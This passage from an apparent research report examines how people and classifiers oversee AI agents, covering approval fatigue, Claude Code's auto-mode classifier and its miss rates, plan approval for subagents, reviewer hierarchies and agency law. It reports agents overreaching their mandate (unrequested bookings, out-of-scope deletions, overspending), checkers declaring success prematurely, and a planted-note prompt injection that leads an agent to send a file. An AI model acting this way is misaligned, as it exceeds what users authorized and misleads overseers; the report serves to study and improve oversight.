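Pochampally then gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked for permission less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the annotators more than any other model, asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of its task runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 19.2% to 15.8%. Some of the decline may be reasonable, because the models no longer saw the proposed action and could choose a milder one. Still, a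 company can't assume that a model that says it would ask will do so when carrying out a task.

The three models tested did much better when a written policy stated which actions needed approval. They then made the right decision in at least 97% of cases, averaged across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. An organisation that wants better escalation should therefore write down when its agents must ask, instead of relying on the agents' judgment.

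### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

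The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer guarding her own database would probably be more careful. The decline over a session may also be partly a selection effect, since testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was about to replace manual approval with an automatic checker, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, human approval would have to be several times better in real use to be a dependable safeguard.

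Approval prompts are part of the problem because they often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line.

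People avoid approval prompts by granting standing permission. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python script, which practically allows everything. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust, and widening an agent's permissions based on that record could be a mistake.

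Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same decline outside the laboratory. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the share of submissions they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

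Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the rise in approvals and the drop in comments, but they did not measure code quality, and better code would have the same effect. They emphasize that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. Some of that link is automatic, because reviewers have less to say about changes they approve.

### Supervising an agent for a day

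People who tire of prompts could instead set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and similar errands. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

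The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had selected in advance which actions needed the person's approval, including all seven overreaches. People in the third group wrote their own policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

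| Group | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model chose what to ask about | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own policy | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The policies cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything, and all three groups let nearly all necessary actions through. But people with policies blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They also blocked about 14 points less than the group with the model, though that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. After counting the time spent writing the rules, the time saved was not statistically reliable either. People felt equally in control in all three groups.

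The policies settled few decisions in advance, because 114 of the 140 rules people wrote were "ask". Those rules sent 199 overreaches back to people for approval, and they approved 133 (67%). In the other groups, people approved 40% and 46%. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaches, as intended, but also blocked 11 necessary actions.

Yan can't say why people with policies approved more. They saw prompts only for kinds of action they had not already banned, so the most reluctant people dropped out of some comparisons. This dropout can't explain the whole result, because the lower blocking rate of 39.6% already includes actions stopped by the "never" rules. People may have assumed that their rules had filtered out anything serious, but the experiment did not test this.

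It is also unclear what these approvals mean. If a user agrees to a $12 travel insurance policy when asked, the agent has authorization to buy it, even though the purchase goes beyond the original task. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider helpful. But some approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants had said an agent should never take certain actions. When their own "ask" rules later prompted them about 56 overreaches of this kind, they approved 24.

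Yan suggests that before people choose an "ask" rule, products show them examples of the prompts it will produce. A product could also learn narrower rules from a user's repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one person, and ask the user to confirm them. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### Losing the skill to supervise

Approval fatigue can set in within an hour, and rest may cure it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also gradually makes people worse at it. A good supervisor has to pay attention, know what the agent has done, and understand the work well enough to spot a mistake. Agents produce more plans, tool calls and explanations than a person can follow, and they ask for approval when their own process needs it. Because the supervisor mostly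 watches, her attention drifts and she gets less practice at the work, which leaves her poorly prepared to step in when something goes wrong.

This argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, yet they still have to handle the rare and difficult cases it can't. Later research found that people who monitor an automated system lose track of its state and tend to accept its suggestions even when these are wrong. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year and reported that early gains in their work had hidden an erosion of expertise.

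Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train models on it, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next model will then produce more of them, and its users will check even less carefully.

The evidence for short-term inattention is much stronger than the evidence that supervising agents destroys skill. Most of the latter comes from other kinds of automation or from people using AI to do a task, which is not quite the same as supervising it. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but this falls far short of showing that a programmer can no longer review code. The feedback loop they describe is plausible, but they cite no one who has observed it from start to finish. They respond to the argument that people will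 adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that an agent asks people to authorize actions, while a search engine returns results to read.

They propose six groups of remedies, some for the developers of agents and some for the organisations that use them.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
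| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the related changes together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The organisation plants known errors and checks whether reviewers catch them |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody reviews work that they benefit from approving |

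Planting errors seems especially useful, because an organisation could then measure how many problems its reviewers notice. Anthropic's experiment used essentially this method on its testers. But records of who missed what are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could use them to judge performance. People may also dislike designs that make them think harder. A reviewer could reasonably write down her own view before five important decisions a day, but not before 400 routine ones. Most of these remedies therefore require someone or something else to handle the routine approvals.

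### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. In coding products, a second model, rather than a person, often decides whether to approve an action. Anthropic began making this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026.

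In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. A separate model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow or block most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. Anthropic also hides tool outputs from the classifier, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

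OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature for actions that would leave its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would leave the sandbox. The reviewing model approves 713 of the 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds another way to proceed in four of the refused cases and asks the user about the other three, so the user gets three questions instead of 720.

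The published error rates vary enormously.

| Checker and test | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real overeager actions (Anthropic, March 2026) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, commands from the tester experiment (Anthropic, August 2026) | 11% | – |
| Codex, invented overeager actions (Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026) | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, maintenance tasks (Yang and colleagues, November 2026) | 54% | 37% |
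| Codex, maintenance tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, maintenance tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 80% | 31% |

Anthropic's March test covered only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. But chance can't explain the gap between the companies' results and those of Yang and colleagues. The companies mostly tested actions that were dangerous in themselves, such as sending secrets to an outside site. Yang and colleagues tested ordinary commands aimed at the wrong person's files or the wrong environment, usually under requests that did not mention the limit. A classifier can recognise a dangerous action from the command, but it needs information about what the user agreed to in order to recognise an unauthorized one.

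Yang and colleagues added their complete statements of the limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The share of bad actions they approved fell to between 8% and 26%, and the share of good ones they blocked fell to 2% or 3%. Stronger models alone did not reliably help. One apparently cut Claude Code's misses from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because it refused to give a full judgment, which the product treats as a block.

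Even with clear limits, some checkers give too little weight to authorization. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorized an action and, separately, how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly because they seemed reversible or small. That policy would prevent many disasters, but it would also allow harmless overreach like the archiving in Emily's mailbox. Anthropic found a related weakness in its classifier, which usually recognised the danger in the actions it failed to block but thought the user had authorized more than they had. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

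Hiding tool results from a checker can also make it miss out-of-scope actions. If an agent cancels a job by its number, an earlier result may be the only evidence that the job belongs to a colleague. In a common test procedure with nine models, Yang and colleagues found that checkers given clear limits approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. A developer has to weigh this improvement against the risk that planted text misleads the checker.

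The classifiers still do well compared with a tired person. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, and its block rate didn't fall over a session. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer is no guarantee and would not stop a model that was hiding its intentions.

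Sending every blocked action to a person would bring back some of the fatigue. Suppose one action in a thousand is overeager and a classifier has the error rates Anthropic reported in March. Out of 10,000 actions, it would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40. A person reviewing those blocks would see five false alarms for every real problem, and might well start approving them without checking. Letting the agent try another route first reduces the number of questions, but it doesn't address Mitchell and colleagues' worry about skill, because people would see only rare, difficult cases and get little practice at judging them.

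### One approval for many subagents

Some products, including the coding agent Devin, ask the user to approve a plan rather than each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But a plan also gives them more to disagree about, so the gap doesn't show that they would notice an unauthorized step.

In the date-library migration, the developer might approve the orchestrator's plan for the whole job. That one decision could replace hundreds of prompts, and she makes it before she gets tired. But if the plan leaves out the payroll condition and she doesn't notice, the mistake reaches all ten subagents, and she may not get another chance to catch it. Because a mistake in the plan can cause losses across the whole run, the plan deserves far more of her time than a single command would.

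She also approves a plan before most of the work is done. The orchestrator has not yet written its instructions to the subagents, and those may differ from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Automatic checks have a similar problem with subagents. Inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so nearly everything the subagent does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has a classifier check the task when the orchestrator hands it over, and the classifier can block the handover. It also reviews the subagent's full record when the subagent finishes, but it then only attaches a warning to the results, after any deletion or payment has already happened.

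A plan approval would be more reliable if it also fixed the subagents' permissions. The developer could approve a list of files for each subagent that excludes payroll, set an expiry time and forbid further handoffs. The credential system would then enforce those limits, and a subagent that needed more access would have to ask a specific question. The approval should also cover totals, such as the budget in the office-equipment example. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a similar approval screen, which links a request to the earlier steps it builds on and shows their cumulative consequences.

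The agents also need to know who can answer which questions. If a subagent asks which date format the new library uses, the orchestrator can tell it. If the subagent asks whether it may edit payroll, the question has to reach the developer, because the orchestrator can't grant permission it never received. Otherwise a subagent could correctly stop and ask, but get approval from another agent that has no authority to give it.

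## How should oversight be arranged when agents can redefine their own task?

An agent that meets something unexpected during a job may need to change its plan, and the new plan may go beyond what its principal agreed to. The agent should be free to propose such a change, but someone with authority over the new work should decide whether it goes ahead. Companies can arrange this in several ways, but researchers have mostly tested how these arrangements affect the quality of the work, and much less often whether they keep agents within their limits.

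### Who may widen the task

| Arrangement | Who can widen the task | Who sees the change | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent, as far as its permissions reach | The user, if she reads the record | The user, if she is watching |
| Fixed workflow | Whoever edits the workflow | Anyone who can read the workflow | Software that refuses any other step |
| Approved plan | The person who approves plans | That person, before the change takes effect | That person, or software that compares actions with the plan |
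| Orchestrator with a bounded mandate | The orchestrator up to fixed ceilings, and the principal beyond them | The principal, if the system reports changes | Software at the ceilings, or the principal at any time |
| Separate reviewer | The agent, if the reviewer lets the change through | The reviewer | The reviewer, if it can block actions and not just comment |

A single agent has no supervisor that might garble its instructions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, such agents almost never took actions that required the user's approval. But if the agent changes its goal, nothing outside it checks whether the new goal still fits the user's request.

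In a fixed workflow, a developer sets the order of the steps and the model carries them out. *Soteria* (2026) describes software that enforces that order by making only certain tools available at each step. In one example, a model handling a cancellation tried to skip a required check. The software blocked the tool call and returned a list of available actions, and the model corrected itself.

Fixed workflows work badly in situations their designers did not foresee. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that when a plan breaks a rule, nearly all the enforcement systems it covered either block the action, log it and continue, or abandon the task. One replaces the offending tool call with a permitted one, but none can revise part of the plan so that it follows every rule and still reaches the goal.

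A person can instead approve a plan that the agent writes for the task at hand. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before it starts, a person sees a card listing the objective, the method, the samples it may use and the number of injections it may make. If the person refuses, the agent can revise the plan and ask again. Once the person approves, the agent works without further prompts, and software checks every submission against the card. Reid and colleagues suggest that approving plans may also help organisations whose risk assessors can't list everything a general-purpose agent might do.

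Approvals can go out of date. GitHub's protections tie an approval to a particular set of code changes, but *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that they don't tie it to the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the company's policy, or the steps that led to the request. The paper's design records the decision inside the workflow and enforces it when the change takes effect. This works only if the agent has no other way to make the change, since an agent with its own key to the repository could skip the check.

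If every small revision needed a second approval, people would soon stop reading the requests. In the date-library migration, the developer needs to know if the orchestrator adds a folder, a larger budget, a new recipient for the company's data, or a new kind of action such as a release, but not that it will convert the tax files before the shipping files. An approval request should also show what earlier steps have led to. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. After reading a note with planted instructions, the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the user can judge the request only if she knows what went into the file.

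An orchestrator with a bounded mandate can change its plan without asking, as long as it stays within limits it can't change. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings: the number of handoffs, the total damage a session could do, irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of separate domains, and computing cost. Ordinary software tracks these ceilings, which can be lowered but not raised as work passes down the chain. *Mandato* (2026) adds that if an agent has to confirm an action with a person, its subagents can't receive permission to take it without confirmation. The ceilings don't restrict the orchestrator's goal, so it could still pursue an unwanted one while staying within them.

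### A manager who can demand rework

A separate reviewer may have the power to comment, block an action, or send work back with instructions. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, September 2026) tested the power to send work back. A flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote one business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Both teams had five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager), with the same models in the same roles. The hierarchical team's manager could reject a colleague's work and order a revision up to twice per report, while the flat team's manager could only comment.

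| Average per report | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity of writing (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens than the flat teams and produced slightly worse reports. A panel of five models scored the reports, and the differences in usefulness (p = 0.009) and clarity (p = 0.030) were only about a tenth of a point, which people might not notice. When two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports, they preferred the flat team's report in 54% of the cases where they had a preference, and they often disagreed with each other.

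The drafts show more clearly that the problem arose during revision. Before any revision, the hierarchical writer's draft was indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and hedging. The second draft typically kept 88% of the earlier text but had almost two more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer mostly left the analysis alone and softened its claims. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its power, the reports were no worse than the flat team's.

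Authority was the main difference between the managers, but the hierarchical manager also read the team's whole shared record, while the flat one reviewed only the latest contribution. Because flat teams never revised, the experiment can't separate the effect of being ordered to revise from the effect of revising. A writer that revised voluntarily after a comment might have hedged just as much.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves work when the manager can verify the work and harms it when the manager can only give an opinion. Their results support only the claim about harm. The laptop's specifications were the easily checked part of each report, and 85 of the 86 reports already had these right, so a manager had almost nothing to correct. They recommend requesting revisions when a check fails or a section is missing, rather than relying on the manager's general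 impression. This seems sensible, but they have not yet tested it.

The experiment did not measure overreach, but it suggests caution about letting a reviewer order rework. Such an order is a new instruction, so a reviewer who returns a repaired invoice file with the comment "fix the tax file as well" has widened the task. The worker may take the comment as authorization, as some workers apparently did with supervisors' orders in Xu and colleagues' tests. A reviewer who enforces scope needs the power to block an action and name the limit it crosses, but not the power to assign new work.

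*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a reviewer of this kind for coding agents. The reviewer allows or blocks each command, much like Claude Code's classifier, but it also receives tool outputs and a report of the command's effects.

A reviewer can also turn a good decision into a bad one. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compared rules for when a reviewer's recommendation should replace an agent's decision, using two models in two synthetic domains, and no rule was best in every setting. Giving reviewers an explicit menu of actions stopped one model from spoiling good decisions, but also kept it from making useful corrections.

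Reviewers also need specific criteria. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that the most significant failure of checking agents is declaring success after running one or two tests and seeing them pass. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a checker told only to see whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets. To check scope, a reviewer could be told to "list every changed file and reject the work if any is outside the shop folder".

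### How much review is enough?

Review takes time, so a company has to decide which work to check. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a way to calculate this. The framework, from June 2026, aims for the least oversight that still meets a chosen standard of quality. It starts by separating how often an agent is right before anyone corrects it (*r*) from how often the finished work is right (*q*). If a reviewer checks a share *k* of the work and catches a share *c* of the errors in it, then

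*q* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *c* × *k*.

Suppose an agent gets 55% of its changes right, its reviewer catches 65% of errors, and the company wants 80% of finished changes to be right. The reviewer then has to check

*k* = (0.80 − 0.55) / (0.45 × 0.65) ≈ 0.85,

or about 85% of the changes. Even if she checks everything, the result can't exceed about 84%. A company that wants 90% therefore needs a better agent, a better reviewer or an easier task, and rearranging the reviews won't help.

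Azevedo calls the ratio *q*/*r* the masking index. In the example it is 0.80/0.55, or about 1.45, so the agent looks 45% more competent than it is. If the company sees only the finished work, it may give the agent more freedom because the reviewer fixed its errors. Azevedo therefore recommends recording results before and after correction and basing the agent's autonomy on the uncorrected results, which is useful advice even if one rejects the rest of the framework.

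The framework sets a ceiling on each agent's autonomy that rises with *r*. Below that ceiling, it distributes work in proportion to

*r* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)),

which is highest when an agent is right 75% of the time. An agent that is right 99% of the time gets less than a third as much weight, which seems wrong. Azevedo explains that reviewing a very reliable agent rarely finds errors, but that is a reason to review its work less, not to give it less work.

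The advice on where to put reviewers is more convincing. Azevedo recommends correcting work near the start of a chain, especially where one agent supplies several others, because an early mistake affects everything that depends on it. In a reconstructed software pipeline, a reviewer passes code to three parallel checks before a final decision on whether to merge it. The framework recommends improving that reviewer, or simplifying the routes after it, before spending more effort on the final decision. The same probably holds for scope. In Xu and colleagues' tests, most of the limits that were lost disappeared at the first handoff, so it makes sense to check the orchestrator's first instructions before ten subagents act on them.

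The framework also estimates how long a system can run before a person needs to step in. In the pipeline, the highest achievable quality is 0.86 and the required quality is 0.75. Subtracting 0.046 from the difference for the complexity of the workflow leaves a margin of 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 per unit of time, the margin runs out after about 5.3 units.

All the evidence comes from simulations and the reconstructed pipeline. The simulations use the same assumptions as the theory, including that the reviewer's catch rate stays constant, although people who approve many requests become less attentive. The framework also works with averages, which suit routine errors better than rare disasters. An agent that stays within scope 99.9% of the time meets most quality targets, but it could still delete a production database.

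Reid and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard against overloading reviewers. An organisation sets a maximum workload for each reviewer, and when someone's workload exceeds that limit, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers.

### Choosing controls by the kind of task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a broader framework for people and AI agents that delegate to each other, possibly through markets in which agents bid for work. Under its five requirements, delegators should keep assessing the agents they use, replace them when conditions change, keep records that others can audit, coordinate at large scale, and avoid failures that spread through the whole system.

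In their framework, the response to a problem depends mainly on whether its effects are reversible. If a subagent fails at a reversible task, the orchestrator can automatically give it to another agent. If the task is irreversible and important, the system has to stop or ask a person. This rule fills a gap in Azevedo's formulas, which treat every error alike.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "contract-first decomposition". An orchestrator may delegate a subtask only if someone can verify the outcome. If no one can, it must divide the subtask further. This should help with quality, but it could make overreach worse, because every further division adds a handoff at which a limit can be lost. An agent may also exceed its scope to achieve an outcome that looks perfect, so the contract would have to specify how the agent may do the work as well as what it must produce.

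For longer chains, they suggest that each agent monitor the one below it. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B sends A a signed summary of C's performance. A doesn't have to watch C, but it relies on B's account. If B left the payroll condition out of its instructions, it could truthfully report that C had completed everything B asked for.

Another proposal addresses agents that carry out any request that doesn't break an obvious rule. Tomašev and colleagues want such agents to recognise when a request that seems safe is ambiguous in context, and then to question it or ask a person. How to build this reliably is an open question, and their framework includes no experiments. Azevedo notes that it also lacks formal bounds. Azevedo's own framework has them, but only because it leaves out most of what Tomašev and colleagues consider.

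### When the other agent belongs to someone else

The arrangements described so far assume that one organisation can inspect and stop every agent involved. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by which rules the agents' owners share.

| Setting | Who can act | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs all the agents | That organisation | Stopping an orchestrator also stops its subagents, and each privileged action needs a fresh authorization check |
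| Several organisations share a set of rules | Each for its own agents, and the shared framework for what passes between them | Agreed meanings for terms such as "place order", logs that each party signs, joint tests, and a delay before transactions become final |
| No central authority | Each for its own agents, and groups of organisations that voluntarily adopt shared standards | A short list of permitted actions, the assumption that any unknown agent may be hostile, or voluntary standards that let agents verify each other |

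In their example of the second setting, a company's agent negotiates the purchase of server hardware. The company authorizes $20,000 by mistake, notices during the negotiation, and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal on its own because the seller has an agreement. If the agent had asked for confirmation before committing, or the marketplace had delayed the deal, the company could have stopped it.

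Reid and colleagues' main contribution is to show where an organisation's control over agents ends. A company may have excellent oversight of its own agents and still be unable to see why a supplier's agent made a request, or to stop that agent. They list possible controls but don't prescribe a particular set or test them together. As of mid-2026, the organisations they consulted rarely connected agents across business functions on purpose, so there is little experience of how these controls work in practice.

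### What the structure costs

Anthropic found that systems with several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task, because the agents duplicate background information, exchange messages and summarise results. A night's work that costs $20 in tokens with one agent could cost $60 to $200 with a team. Anthropic has seen companies spend months building such teams, then get equivalent results by improving one agent's instructions.

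Oversight also depends on how a company divides the work among agents. Anthropic advises having the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, because a second agent would lack the context behind the first agent's choices. In one experiment, a team with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. This is a reason not to divide duties just to keep agents in check. A separate checker is an exception because it can run tests or compare a list of changed files with the mandate without knowing how the work was done.

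For some tasks, a more elaborate structure is clearly worth using. In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (December 2026), Lattimer, Chong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard problems in research mathematics. Independent agents solved 8 of them (35%) and a team of four solved 13 (57%). A system that worked in phases, exploring alternative ideas and having a team check each promising answer, solved 18 (78%). The sample is small, but the improvement is large. In a separate test called ProgramLab, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as several teams. The better structure varied by task, and choosing it gained up to 13 percentage points.

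Lattimer and colleagues call this field "agent management science" and take many of their ideas from research on human organisations. Their mathematical results concern correct answers, and an agent attempting a proof has few chances to misuse a credential. Gains this large will still encourage companies to use more agents and more layers. Companies therefore also need to measure whether a structure that solves more problems causes more overreach, as extra levels of supervisors did in Xu and colleagues' tests.

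### Which arrangements have been tested against overreach?

| Arrangement | Evidence on staying within limits | Evidence on quality or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Reserved actions in 0.4% of tasks (Xu and colleagues) | 85.1% of the same tasks completed |
| Fixed workflow | 78.2% of turns in role, compared with 67.4% when only the prompt described roles (Maliha and colleagues) | 66.8% of tasks completed, compared with 59.2% |
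| Approved plan | No direct comparison | Fewer prompts, but no measured effect on the work |
| Orchestrator | Reserved actions in 2.7% to 19.8% of tasks without a bounded mandate (Xu and colleagues) | 93.9% to 98.6% of tasks completed; teams generally use 3 to 10 times the tokens (Anthropic) |
| Separate reviewer | Automatic checkers approved 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions when the request stated the limits (Yang and colleagues) | Rework used 51.5% more tokens and slightly lowered quality (Agachan and colleagues) |

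Most of the evidence for bounded mandates comes from tests of individual parts, such as narrowing an agent's credentials. Those tests did not measure whether an orchestrator with such limits overreaches less during ordinary work. Plan approval has the weakest evidence, although it may be the most natural arrangement for someone who wants to keep control without answering hundreds of prompts.

The rows come from different tasks and models, so they can't show which arrangement is best. Researchers could test all five arrangements on the same tasks, with each task containing a tempting problem outside the agent's mandate. They would need to count unauthorized actions, completed tasks, interruptions and tokens, because an arrangement can improve one of these while worsening others.

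### A fault at two in the morning

Suppose an orchestrator maintains a company's online shop overnight. Its mandate is to update old software libraries and keep the tests passing, and the payment system is off limits. One of its subagents discovers that the payment system is charging some customers twice. More customers lose money while the orchestrator waits.

A single agent with broad permissions might fix the fault immediately, but it could also make the problem worse, and the payments team might not learn of the change until morning. An agent in a fixed workflow would continue with the libraries or stop, unless the developer had included a step for reporting faults elsewhere. Without that step, customers would keep paying twice until someone noticed.

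If a person must approve changes to the plan, the agent can send an amendment to the engineer on call. That engineer needs authority over payments, since the shop's developer can't grant access she doesn't have. The system must also treat silence as a refusal. A reviewing agent that examined only the code might approve a repair to payments because it was correct, so it needs a copy of the mandate and an instruction to reject even good changes to payments.

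An orchestrator with a bounded mandate can do useful work while it waits for the engineer to answer. If its mandate lets it read the payment logs, it can collect examples of the fault, reproduce it on a test copy and prepare a repair. The engineer can then approve that exact version, and the release software can block any other.

The company could also authorize one emergency action in advance, such as pausing new payments. An engineer can undo a pause, but an agent's errors in refunding customers or editing their records could be much harder to reverse. A pause still loses sales, so the company should decide beforehand how many double charges justify one and whom the orchestrator must notify.

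If another company runs the payment system, the orchestrator can't repair it even with the engineer's approval. It can stop the shop from sending new payments and report the fault through a contact the two companies have agreed on. Signed logs from both companies would help determine whether the shop sent each payment twice or the payment company processed it twice.

None of this requires a large team every night. One agent can update the libraries and start a subagent only when it finds something to investigate, which avoids most of the extra token cost. If the engineer doesn't answer, payments should stay paused and the fault unrepaired until morning. A company that can't accept those lost sales should put a second engineer on call rather than give the orchestrator access to payments.

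## Who is responsible when a chain of agents exceeds its mandate?

Nobody can sue an AI agent or make it pay, so responsibility for an overreach falls on the people and companies behind it. How they should divide that responsibility is largely unsettled, particularly when several companies each run part of the chain. The question arises even in simple cases, such as one Vogel recounts in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (2026). The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved.

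### Ideas from the law of agency

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, summarises the US law on people who act for others. Courts often rely on it, although it isn't a statute. Writers on AI agents borrow several of its ideas, which are easiest to see with a human buyer whose employer lets her spend up to $5,000 on chairs.

- **Actual authority** covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said or done. The buyer may order $4,000 worth of chairs, and probably also pay for delivery, because actual authority includes steps that are necessary or incidental to the job.
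- **Apparent authority** protects outsiders. If the buyer orders $6,000 worth, the supplier may still be able to hold the employer to the deal. The supplier must have reasonably believed that she had the authority, and that belief must come from something the employer said or did, such as paying for similar orders in the past. She can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.
- **Ratification** is approval after the fact. If the employer knows the important facts and decides to keep the extra chairs, the law treats the order as if the buyer had been authorized all along.
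- **Subagency** arises when an agent appoints someone else to do part of the work. The agent needs authority to make the appointment, and then answers to the principal for what the subagent does. In this legal sense, a subagent is a person or company, not a program.

Yeh had only asked what was available, so by analogy the assistant had no actual authority to book. The restaurant might have claimed apparent authority if he had let the assistant book tables there before. If he had gone to the dinner, he would probably have ratified the booking.

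### Where the analogy fails

The Restatement's definition of agency, which Zhang and colleagues quote, applies only if the agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act". Software can't consent in the legal sense. According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

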